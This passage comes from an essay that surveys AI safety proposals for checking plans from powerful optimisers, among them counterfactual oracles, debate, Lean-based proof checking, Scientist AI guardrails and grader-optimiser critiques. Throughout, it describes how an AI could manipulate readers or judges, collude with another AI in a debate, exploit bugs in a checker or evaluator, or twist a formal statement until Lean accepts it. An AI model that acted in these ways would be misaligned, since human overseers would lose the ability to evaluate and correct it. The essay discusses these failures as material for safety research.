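Thirty bits can encode only two words from a vocabulary of about 33,000, and a paragraph needs far more, so nobody could check every possible paragraph. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that people could instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, but nobody knows that length. In the persuasion experiments, it took several minutes of conversation to move opinions by a few points, which suggests a word or two would be fairly safe to read.

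But an answer that is safe to read may not be safe to act on. If the oracle wrongly answers "yes" to "Is this bridge safe to open?", people could die. Whoever checks the list of permitted answers therefore has to consider what people will do after each answer, as well as how it reads. If a structural engineer has approved thirty library designs and the oracle may only name one of them, the worst it can do is pick the worst of thirty sound designs. Like limiting a search to the results of 25 decisions, this gives good protection, but it prevents the oracle from proposing a library that nobody has thought of.

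People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they score it, so the oracle can also gain by making its answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. If investors rush to buy the shares the oracle names, the oracle could be right about a company that would otherwise have done badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't change when people hear it.

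Some answers are also hard to score. If a foundation asks which research project is most likely to succeed and then funds only that one, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The foundation can judge the difference subjectively. This makes the design more widely useful but brings back the weaknesses of human judgement, since the oracle might choose the project whose staff write the most impressive reports.

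The limit on length must also apply across answers. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry a thousand bits, enough to spell out a long message, so the oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. Using several oracles doesn't by itself avoid this limit. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, because both would benefit from being released.

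### Letting each person see only a small piece

Christiano has proposed a similar limit on what people see while they supervise an AI. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of a helpful person working together on a question. An "attack" is a series of messages that makes one of them stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more copies protects the group if one of them has a bad day, but it doesn't protect against an attack, because messages that turn one copy against the project will do the same to every other copy that reads them.

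Christiano would therefore have the group break each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so that nobody has to take in anything as complicated as the original question. This removes information. Someone answering "When did this happen?" can't tell whether the full question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu, and won't see most of an argument hidden in that question.

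Christiano measures a query's complexity by how rarely it would turn up if someone generated queries at random. If µ(Q) is the probability of getting query Q, then Q's complexity is −log µ(Q). A query that turns up once in 100 million tries has a complexity of about 27 bits. He is sure that this isn't quite the right definition, but it allows an estimate of how much testing the proposal needs.

One person who writes a query every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that testers deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a team could plausibly test the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10^8 queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10^30, but he isn't sure where in between the danger starts. If every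 phrase were equally likely, 10^8 queries would cover all two-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and 10^30 would cover phrases of seven or eight words.

The drawback is that people can no longer use any skill they can't break into steps. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to the researcher Wei Dai. A good translator reads a whole sentence and often can't explain how she arrived at her version. If nobody in a group is allowed to read a whole sentence, the group will translate badly, and if the work is divided finely enough, the group may know no French at all and have to recommend a dictionary. If one member of the library panel checks a beam and another counts the fire exits, a seductive drawing can't mislead them, but they also can't tell whether the reading room would be pleasant to sit in.

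Christiano accepts this loss because the group could still consult outside sources, including human experts, though it would have to weigh the value of their advice against the risk that the advice contains an attack. It is also unclear whether enough tiny steps can add up to intelligent thought. There are so few possible queries that people could write down all their answers in advance and be replaced by a table of them. The proposal works only if enough lookups in that table can solve hard problems.

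The group can still go wrong even if nobody sees an attack. Suppose one person asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values, and another asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question is reasonable, but together they start a search for whatever scores highest on an imperfect description of what someone wants, which is how marketing worlds arise. Christiano thinks the people involved would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid them, and that good sense alone would probably not be enough.

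### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It relies on removing the reward for influencing the reader. Suppose the town wants to know how many people will visit its new library in the first year:

1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random process then decides what happens to the answer, with a 1% chance of "erasure".
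3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits a year, compares the answer with the number of visitors and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Suppose an honest forecast scores 0.6 out of 1 on average. The oracle could instead write a message with no accurate information about visitors that persuades any reader to give it full marks.

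| | Honest forecast | Manipulative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle, whose readers award the marks | 0.6 | 1 |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read (99%) | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer unread (1%) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Counterfactual oracle, average reward | 0.006 | 0 |

The manipulative answer earns the ordinary oracle more reward but earns the counterfactual oracle less, because persuasion works only on readers and the counterfactual oracle gets no reward when someone reads its answer. The rewards are tiny, but a machine that maximises its reward will still choose an answer that earns 0.006 over one that earns nothing.

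The automatic system needs a score that is highest, on average, for an honest forecast. One such score is −(F − o)^2, where o is the forecast and F is the true number. The oracle's best answer is then its expected value of F if nobody reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. With training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right for that company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. An oracle scored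 on published forecasts could learn to give that answer, which would raise the company's profit from 6 to 10.5.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be just what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acts on them. An ordinary oracle would be penalised for warning of a flood that the town then prevented, but a counterfactual oracle would not.

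The design has several practical drawbacks. The automatic system must find the right answer without help from anyone who has read the oracle's answer. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a treatment works has to try the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. The same question also must not go to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict what would happen once people had read the second one's answer. And the oracle learns only from erasures. With a 1% chance of erasure, collecting 1,000 scored examples would take about 100,000 questions, and the town would have to manage without an answer about 1,000 times. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the machine uses for planning.

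Removing an oracle's reward for influencing readers doesn't make all its answers harmless to read. If someone asks which of a thousand molecules is the most poisonous, the correct answer is dangerous because it is correct. If the oracle is asked to predict a text, such as a future research paper, an accurate prediction will include any persuasion the author put there. And if the oracle is scored only on a number but may also add commentary, the score does nothing to keep the commentary harmless.

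The argument also assumes that the oracle maximises the reward its designers chose, and that it can't fool the automatic system. If that system had a weakness, a strong search would probably find it.

The biggest limitation for anyone choosing between possible futures is that human approval can't be part of the score, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. This removes the pressure that produces marketing worlds, but it also rules out questions such as "Which future would we like best?", since no automatic system could score the answer.

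### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also want to remove the incentive to please people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show people how uncertain the answers were. The paper presents a design and a research plan, not a finished system.

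One proposal is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an AI agent's planned action would cause serious harm, and the agent could go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

If this worked as intended, it would remove the main cause of flattery and convincing wrong answers, because training would never reward the system for being liked. It would not stop the system from giving people dangerous truths. Its predictions could also come true because people believed them, unless the question specified that nobody would hear the answer. And although the system itself wouldn't act, people could build an agent around it by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out whatever it recommended.

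A guardrail of this kind also evaluates plans, so a strong search could select the rare ones it misjudges. If an AI agent generated millions of plans and kept the one with the lowest estimated risk, that plan could easily be one whose danger the Scientist AI had underestimated. Its uncertainty estimates would help only if they were suitably high for the plans it misjudged.

### Accepting only what a computer can check

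A mathematical proof is unusual because a simple program can check it, however clever or dishonest its author. Yudkowsky used this idea on Arbital to design a very restricted oracle, the "Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle", named after the standard axioms of set theory. People give it a mathematical statement, and it searches for a proof. A trusted program checks any proof it finds, and people learn only whether one has passed. They never see the proof, so the oracle can't use it to persuade or injure them. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be made safe, but he couldn't see how to use it to save the world.

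The checking program has to be sound. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats mathematical software as an oracle limited to one subject. It warns that a more powerful AI might use flaws in the software to manipulate the person relying on it.

Mathematicians now check AI-written proofs by computer, though usually with less secrecy. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small part of it called the kernel does the checking, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The kernel has been written in several programming languages, and a mistake in one version is unlikely to occur in the others.

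On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belonged to 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

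The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. This is some evidence that computer checking helps, though three papers sharing one mistake are a very small sample. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but was worried about those without Lean proofs.

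Lean code alone is not enough either. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises testing AI-written Lean code further before trusting it. As of mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's release. The post also mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean and the worry that AI systems will exploit any such bugs to get proofs accepted.

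A later case came close to Yudkowsky's oracle. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the AI model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable explanation. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, two organisations that work on Lean confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and proved it, and independent checking programs examined the logic. People therefore have good reason to believe the theorem without having read the argument, so they can't have been persuaded by its style. But they have learned little else, because mathematicians usually want to know why something is true, and they can't yet get that from the code in a form they can follow.

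A correct proof can still be dangerous. If the theorem stated that a certain method breaks a widely used form of encryption, Lean would accept a valid proof and anyone could read the method. Yudkowsky's oracle would hide the proof, but people would still learn that the method worked.

### When the formal statement leaves something out

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to check separately that the statement means what people think it means. This takes care even in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, which introduces a set of 68 problems for AI systems, acknowledges that the problem statements may contain errors. AI translated 18 of them into Lean, and Epoch's staff are not Lean experts.

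The same difficulty affects anyone who uses Lean to check an argument written in ordinary language. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof was not a translation of the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. So the result may well be right, but the Lean check doesn't support the argument in the paper.

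Bastounis and colleagues explain how such a mismatch can arise. If success means producing code that Lean accepts, an AI can succeed by changing the meaning of what it is translating. This is Goodhart's law again, with acceptance by Lean as the measure. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any computational problem. Because this result concerns all possible texts, it doesn't rule out a few experts agreeing on what one short theorem means.

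Plans that affect the physical world are much harder to state formally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

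For the library, the model might describe the building materials and the weight of snow in winter, and the specification might say that the roof must hold. The verifier would then reject the unsound design even if the panel loved the drawings, which is an advantage over asking the panel to look harder. But the roof could still fall in if the model left out the damp that rots its timbers. The library might also have a sound roof but no windows, because nobody had included readers' need for daylight in the specification.

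Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about missing attributes can apply to a specification too, so a strong search can make its omissions worse. A specification that asks only for a minimum standard is safer, because the search gains nothing by exceeding it.

Proofs are most useful when people can state the main danger precisely, such as a roof collapsing or a program sending data to the wrong place. To prove that a whole future was good, someone would first have to write down everything that makes a future good. Christiano's proposal about long reflection was meant to avoid that.

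## Can other examiners, human or AI, check candidates for us?

Nobody can yet write down what makes a future good in a form a computer could check, so somebody has to judge the largest plans. An examiner working alone may have the weaknesses that the search exploited, but she could ask colleagues or experts for help, or use AI systems as capable as the one that made the plan. How much this would help depends largely on whether checking a plan is easier than inventing it.

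### Is checking easier than inventing?

Yudkowsky says people can't check the plans that matter most. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect very capable AI to kill everyone, considers "pivotal acts", single actions large enough to stop anyone from building a deadly AI. It argues that a plan for such an act would have to rely on things people don't know, since otherwise they could already carry it out, so they couldn't use their own knowledge to work out everything it would do. In a related point about manipulation, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who would not see why the air comes out cold.

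However, that person could check a finished air conditioner by standing in front of it and feeling the cold air. Christiano appeals to this kind of practical experience in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He says that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. For example, it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a chip than to design it. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on one pivotal act. AI systems could instead make many smaller contributions, such as AI safety research, that people could check along the way.

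Yudkowsky's claim requires that the plans that matter can't be split into parts people could test safely. Christiano's requires that checking is easy enough for people to do, not just easier than inventing. If people would need a million years to invent a plan and a thousandth of that to check it, checking would still take them a thousand years.

Checking must also remain easy when the plan's author wants to deceive. Even honest mistakes can survive for a long time. Mathematicians accepted for eleven years Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, before one found the flaw. It seems to Christiano that making a useless chip that would convince experts is much harder than making a useful one, and that finding an argument against the fake would be easier still. That seems right for chips, because people can run them.

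In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. He has argued that the hard part of checking expert work is knowing what to ask. Someone who can't program may see that a program works today without thinking to ask whether anyone will be able to modify it next year.

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a middle position. It is more optimistic about AI safety research that experiments or formal methods can test than about conceptual research, and expresses hope that the first kind will help with the second. This seems sensible, but a plan for the whole future is close to the worst case for checking, because nobody can try it out first and few people would know what to ask about it.

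### Paying somebody to find the fault

An examiner who doesn't know what to ask could have a second AI look for faults. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems in a game that works as follows:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
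4. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training makes each of them better at winning.

The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth convincingly, and after training, people can ask a question and use the answer without holding a debate.

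Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and Bob says this is false. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check herself. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

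Suppose a search returns a million-page plan for a city that charms everyone who reads about it. Alice, who proposed the plan, says that the residents govern themselves. Bob says they don't, because the software that counts their votes discards votes for options it rates poorly. Alice replies that an independent office audits the count. Bob then quotes a line on page 612,044 under which the same software appoints the auditors. The judge can check that line in a minute, without reading the rest of the plan.

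This also gives the judge some protection from what she is examining. Irving and colleagues note that the opponent can warn about a harmful answer while most of it stays hidden. They doubt that one short sentence could take over somebody's mind, and think the opponent could win by pointing out any longer attempt. A revised edition of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is less hopeful, saying that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape their control just by producing outputs for them to look at. Experiments on persuasion have found nothing that powerful, but they used much weaker systems.

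A search might select plans that win debates, so Armstrong could call debate one more filter. But Bob can become more capable along with Alice, while an ordinary filter has the same gaps however strong the search becomes. Debate works only if Alice and Bob are about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues would therefore use two copies of the same model.

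The judge doesn't improve in the same way. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so if Alice opens with a falsehood that fits the judge's beliefs, Bob may never persuade the judge otherwise. A siren world would appeal to this bias because it confirms the viewer's own ideas about a good life. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing people who are less prone to the bias, or training them.

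Alice and Bob might also cooperate. The rules give them no reason to, since one can gain only at the other's expense, but the AI systems may care about something outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants staples submitting designs to a checker that secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its design. He thinks this would take more than human-level intelligence, because the AI systems would have to verify each other's commitments. Irving and colleagues similarly worry that a debater might hack the system so that both sides win for ever.

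### How accurate are the judges?

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

| How the pixels were chosen | Judge's accuracy with four pixels | Judge's accuracy with six pixels |
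|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| By debaters, with the liar free to change its story | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| By debaters, with the liar committed to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Debate helped a great deal, especially when the lying debater had to commit to one story. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show.

Later experiments have used written arguments, often about stories that the debaters can read and the judge can't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) says that debate did not make judges more accurate in a 2022 experiment but did in a 2023 one. It also found that training models to win debates, with each side having the right answer half the time, made judges more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan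 et al., 2024) reported that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of a weaker language model from 48% to 76%. The judges also did better as the debaters became stronger.

The evidence remains limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026), a theoretical paper, still describes debate experiments as showing only "some positive signs" and notes that most used language models as judges as well as debaters.

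The judge in the story experiments also has an easier problem than someone examining a siren world would. She lacks information, which a debater can supply by quoting the right passage. Someone examining a superhuman plan might read every page and still not understand it. Irving and colleagues recommended testing debaters who know more than the judge because AI systems that think better than people were not yet available for most tasks.

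*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could judge debates accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. This now matters in practice, because the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 were more persuasive than champion debaters, and people listening to the AI systems rarely noticed false claims. But those listeners had nobody to point out the false claims, which an opponent could do in a debate.

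### Faults that nobody can find

A debater can point out a fault in an opponent's argument only if he knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe tests in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to counter them. For example, a debater might say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited them. When the debaters are AIs, the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the system saved when it made the statement, and ask what it meant.

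They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody has factorised. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can claim that it must be, because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims about its factors is false, but would have to factorise the number to find out which.

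Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct arguments with the same weakness for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell them from honest ones. A judge who learned to distrust that one argument could therefore still be misled by others. To make a misleading argument of this kind, the debater repeatedly adds a substantial claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After many steps, they are likely to have several false claims to build on, without knowing which are false.

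Suppose the case for the charming city has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If Bob honestly says there is a mistake he can't find, the debate looks much like one in which the city is fine and Bob is lying.

The AI might not be able to write out every step for the judge either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument an AI can check quickly may become far too long for even the AI to write out if every step must be simple enough for a person to check.

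Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish only arguments short enough to be searched for a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions don't have arguments like these. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something because of long experience, but unable to give a layperson a chain of steps that justifies the same confidence.

### Estimating instead of searching

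Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a partial answer, which is to stop requiring Bob to find the fault. In their version of debate:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach something that a person can judge directly.
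5. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she named the right direction. Bob loses what she gains.

Suppose Alice offers Bob ten claims and one is false, but neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, while remaining certain that they aren't all true. Alice now has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. She will probably pick a true claim, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims again, his error falls to about 1 point, so she earns very little.

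Bob could use the same method to cast doubt on a true argument, so an honest Alice needs an argument that can tolerate small chances of error in its parts. The paper calls an argument "ρ-stable" if, whenever each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of the studies find this has ρ = 4. A 1% chance of error in each study leaves at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. For a chain of 1,000 claims that must all be true, ρ is 1,000, so a 0.1% chance of error in each could make the argument worthless.

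Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win against any Bob if she can answer every smaller question it raises. They also prove that Bob can beat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable, using not much more computing power than Alice. The method therefore rejects some true arguments, but it is hard to win with a false one.

The claim that a city contains no hidden misery looks unstable, because one hidden dungeon among a million buildings would make it false. Alice would do badly if she argued building by building, even if the city were good. But she needs only one stable argument, and she might base it on many separate safeguards, most of which would have to fail before anyone could hide a dungeon.

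Two details make the guarantee weaker for a very strong search. Bob wins on average over some range of questions, but a search that goes through enough plans may return one of the exceptions. Also, the limit on Bob's extra computing grows by a factor of eight for each claim that Alice adds to a round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. (The main theorem originally contained a mistake, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected. Even a proof about checking arguments needed a second look.)

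### Can an AI screen what people read?

The examiner could also have an AI read everything first and warn her about anything manipulative. Christiano has argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. His clearest case is an attacker who generates many messages and sends the one he predicts will work best. A defender with an equally good AI can make the same prediction. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 chose some of their replies this way, and an assistant with the same prediction model could have told the listener how much each reply was likely to persuade her.

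The assistant could then block the message, explain the mistake it was likely to cause or give less weight to the examiner's reaction. If it knew that a certain presentation added about 14 points to the panel's score for any library, good or bad, it could subtract 14 points. More generally, Christiano argues that if the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't expect to push the assistant's conclusions in a chosen direction, because the assistant will already have allowed for the attempt.

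Having an assistant check candidates for us works only if the assistant is trustworthy and at least as capable as the attacker. The assistant may also have weaknesses, as did the language models that marked empty replies as correct.

Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which the message reads like an ordinary conversation about philosophy or how people ought to live, but an AI has optimised it to lead the reader to a particular conclusion. The conclusion may be wrong in a way that neither the reader nor her assistant can detect, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical argument reliably lead to the truth. Knowing that the message will change her mind doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, since a good argument would change it too.

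Christiano answers that a pattern may show up over time. Suppose the attacker writes two natural-sounding messages each time and sends the one that favours his conclusion more. The assistant never sees the rejected ones, so it can learn very little from a single message. But each message he sends has a 75% chance of being more favourable than a typical one. Of 20 messages, about 15 will be, and a count that high would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. However, an honest person who believed the conclusion would also keep arguing for it, and if the conclusion were true, good reasoning would keep leading towards it.

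Dai also considered an assistant that flagged anything a person would not normally say. People who had honestly changed their minds would then look manipulated, and moral progress would depend on which opinions the filters classed as normal. A filter trained on opinions from 1800 might well have blocked arguments for interracial marriage.

Christiano would rather people put off difficult moral questions until the world is safer, and meanwhile tell their assistants not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. This could work for an examiner choosing a library, but one who has to choose a future can't put off those questions.

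### Could a world be terrible in a way nobody could explain?

Debate and screening both assume that a capable critic could explain anything badly wrong with a plan. Armstrong questioned this in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). By a hellworld he meant a world that is terrible by people's own values, though it might look wonderful. He thought some hellworlds would probably be impossible to describe to us, because there is a limit to what anyone can explain to people, and a lower limit if the explanation must not change their values.

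But he also thought that a trustworthy AI could always give some summary. It could at least name the value that the world violated and explain how that value followed from things people already cared about. If even this were impossible, it would be hard to see how the world went against people's values, since those values come from the people themselves.

The argument is fairly convincing, but a summary helps only if the listener has reason to believe it. In a debate, Bob might say that the city violates a value the judge would come to hold after long reflection, for reasons she can't yet follow, and Alice would deny it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments may depend on concepts the judge can't understand, or on ways of reasoning that a debater can't convince her are sound.

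If the judge believed Bob whenever he said this, he could defeat every plan, including the good ones. If she never believed him, Alice could win with a real hellworld. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle, and reward him if he showed why. The judge could then turn down the city without deciding who was right. But she might also have to turn down most good futures, if they differed so much from the present that nobody could fully explain them to her.

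## Can a planner be built that does not exploit its evaluator's mistakes?

Smaller searches, restricted outputs and extra examiners are ways of coping with a machine that looks for whatever scores highest. Some researchers would rather not build that machine. An architect who only wants high marks has a reason to study the panel's blind spots, and the cleverer he is, the more of them he will find. They hope to build a planner that is more like an architect who wants the town to have a good library, and who has no reason to study the blind spots however clever he is.

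### Telling a machine to optimise a person

Arbital's *User maximization* suggests a simple way to spot the problem in a design, by checking whether any part of the quantity the machine is supposed to maximise depends on what a person says or does. If it does, the designers have told the machine to optimise the person.

The article's example is an AI that maximises the probability of its user's instructions being carried out. The AI can raise this probability by getting the user to give it easier instructions, even though its goal sounds obedient. Suppose a mayor asks for a library, which the AI has a 60% chance of completing. The AI has a 90% chance of persuading the mayor to ask instead for a park bench, which it could complete 99% of the time.

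| What the AI maximises | Score if it starts on the library | Score if it first argues for a bench |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of fulfilling whatever the mayor ends up asking for | 60% | 95% |
| The chance of fulfilling the mayor's original request | 60% | 6% |

The 95% combines a 90% chance that the mayor agrees to a bench, which the AI will almost certainly deliver, with a 10% chance that the mayor refuses and the AI has to try for the library. In the top row, the instructions are a variable in the formula, so the AI can improve its score by changing them. Arguing for a bench only hinders the AI in the bottom row, where the instructions are constant.

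If the AI's instructions are fixed, it has no reason to change its plan when the mayor realises next week that the town needs a clinic more than a library. Fixed instructions also don't help when the request is about people's reactions. If the mayor had asked for a library that residents would enjoy, the AI could succeed by changing what they enjoy.

Armstrong's marketing worlds come from a formula of this sort, because the planner maximises the inspectors' approval. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by being scored only on answers that nobody reads.

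### Diamonds, and high marks for diamonds

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in two essays (the first written with Garrett Baker) that several well-known proposals for safe AI would produce the wrong sort of agent. He called it a "grader-optimiser", an agent whose main or only aim is to get high evaluations from its evaluator, or "grader".

Many agents evaluate their plans without being grader-optimisers. For example, someone might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimiser if all he wanted in life was to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun.

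Turner's main example is an AI built to make diamonds. Its designers might give it an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and make the AI want the highest prediction it can get. The AI then cares about diamonds only because plans that produce them sometimes score well. If another plan produced no diamonds but caused the evaluator to predict a billion, the AI would prefer that plan. It could do this without tampering with any equipment. The score could even be hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while, and the AI would look for plans that Einstein would overrate.

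Turner also compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about doing what his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans slightly too highly if they involve being near the gym. The child who wants high ratings begins to work a little less and hang around the gym a little more. If he became superintelligent, he might work out that a strange string of scribbles on a blackboard would make her rate a plan ten million instead of her usual eight or nine. The child who cares about working hard would have no reason to use the scribbles, because he isn't trying to get a high rating.

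Turner thinks a superintelligent grader-optimiser would exploit its evaluator even if its task were as simple as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, so he doesn't blame the problem on the complexity of human values. He allows one exception, an evaluator that gives full marks to one exact plan and zero to everything else. This leaves nothing to exploit, but its makers must already know the plan they want. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat more intelligent than the agent.

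The same criticism applies to Christiano's proposal for defining a goal by long reflection if the AI aims to find whatever the imagined person would score highest. Wei Dai replied that, if he were that person and had 5,000 years, he would spend the first 4,999 carefully improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate a plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that the AI would still defeat him unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust. This seems right if the AI considers every plan, but a person who refuses to look is harder to exploit than one who agrees to judge every plan she is shown.

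### A planner that chooses what to think about

An AI that wanted diamonds would still have to judge its own plans, and its judgement would have flaws too. Turner argues that it wouldn't be fooled by plans that exploit those flaws, because it also decides how to search for plans, and it makes that decision with the aim of getting diamonds.

Suppose an AI whose goal is to make diamonds considers examining every possible plan and following whichever looks best. It can predict that the winner would probably be a plan that fooled it, perhaps by requiring it to imagine a hostile superintelligence in enough detail for the superintelligence to persuade it. Following that plan would not produce many diamonds, so the AI decides against the search and spends its time on better ways of making them.

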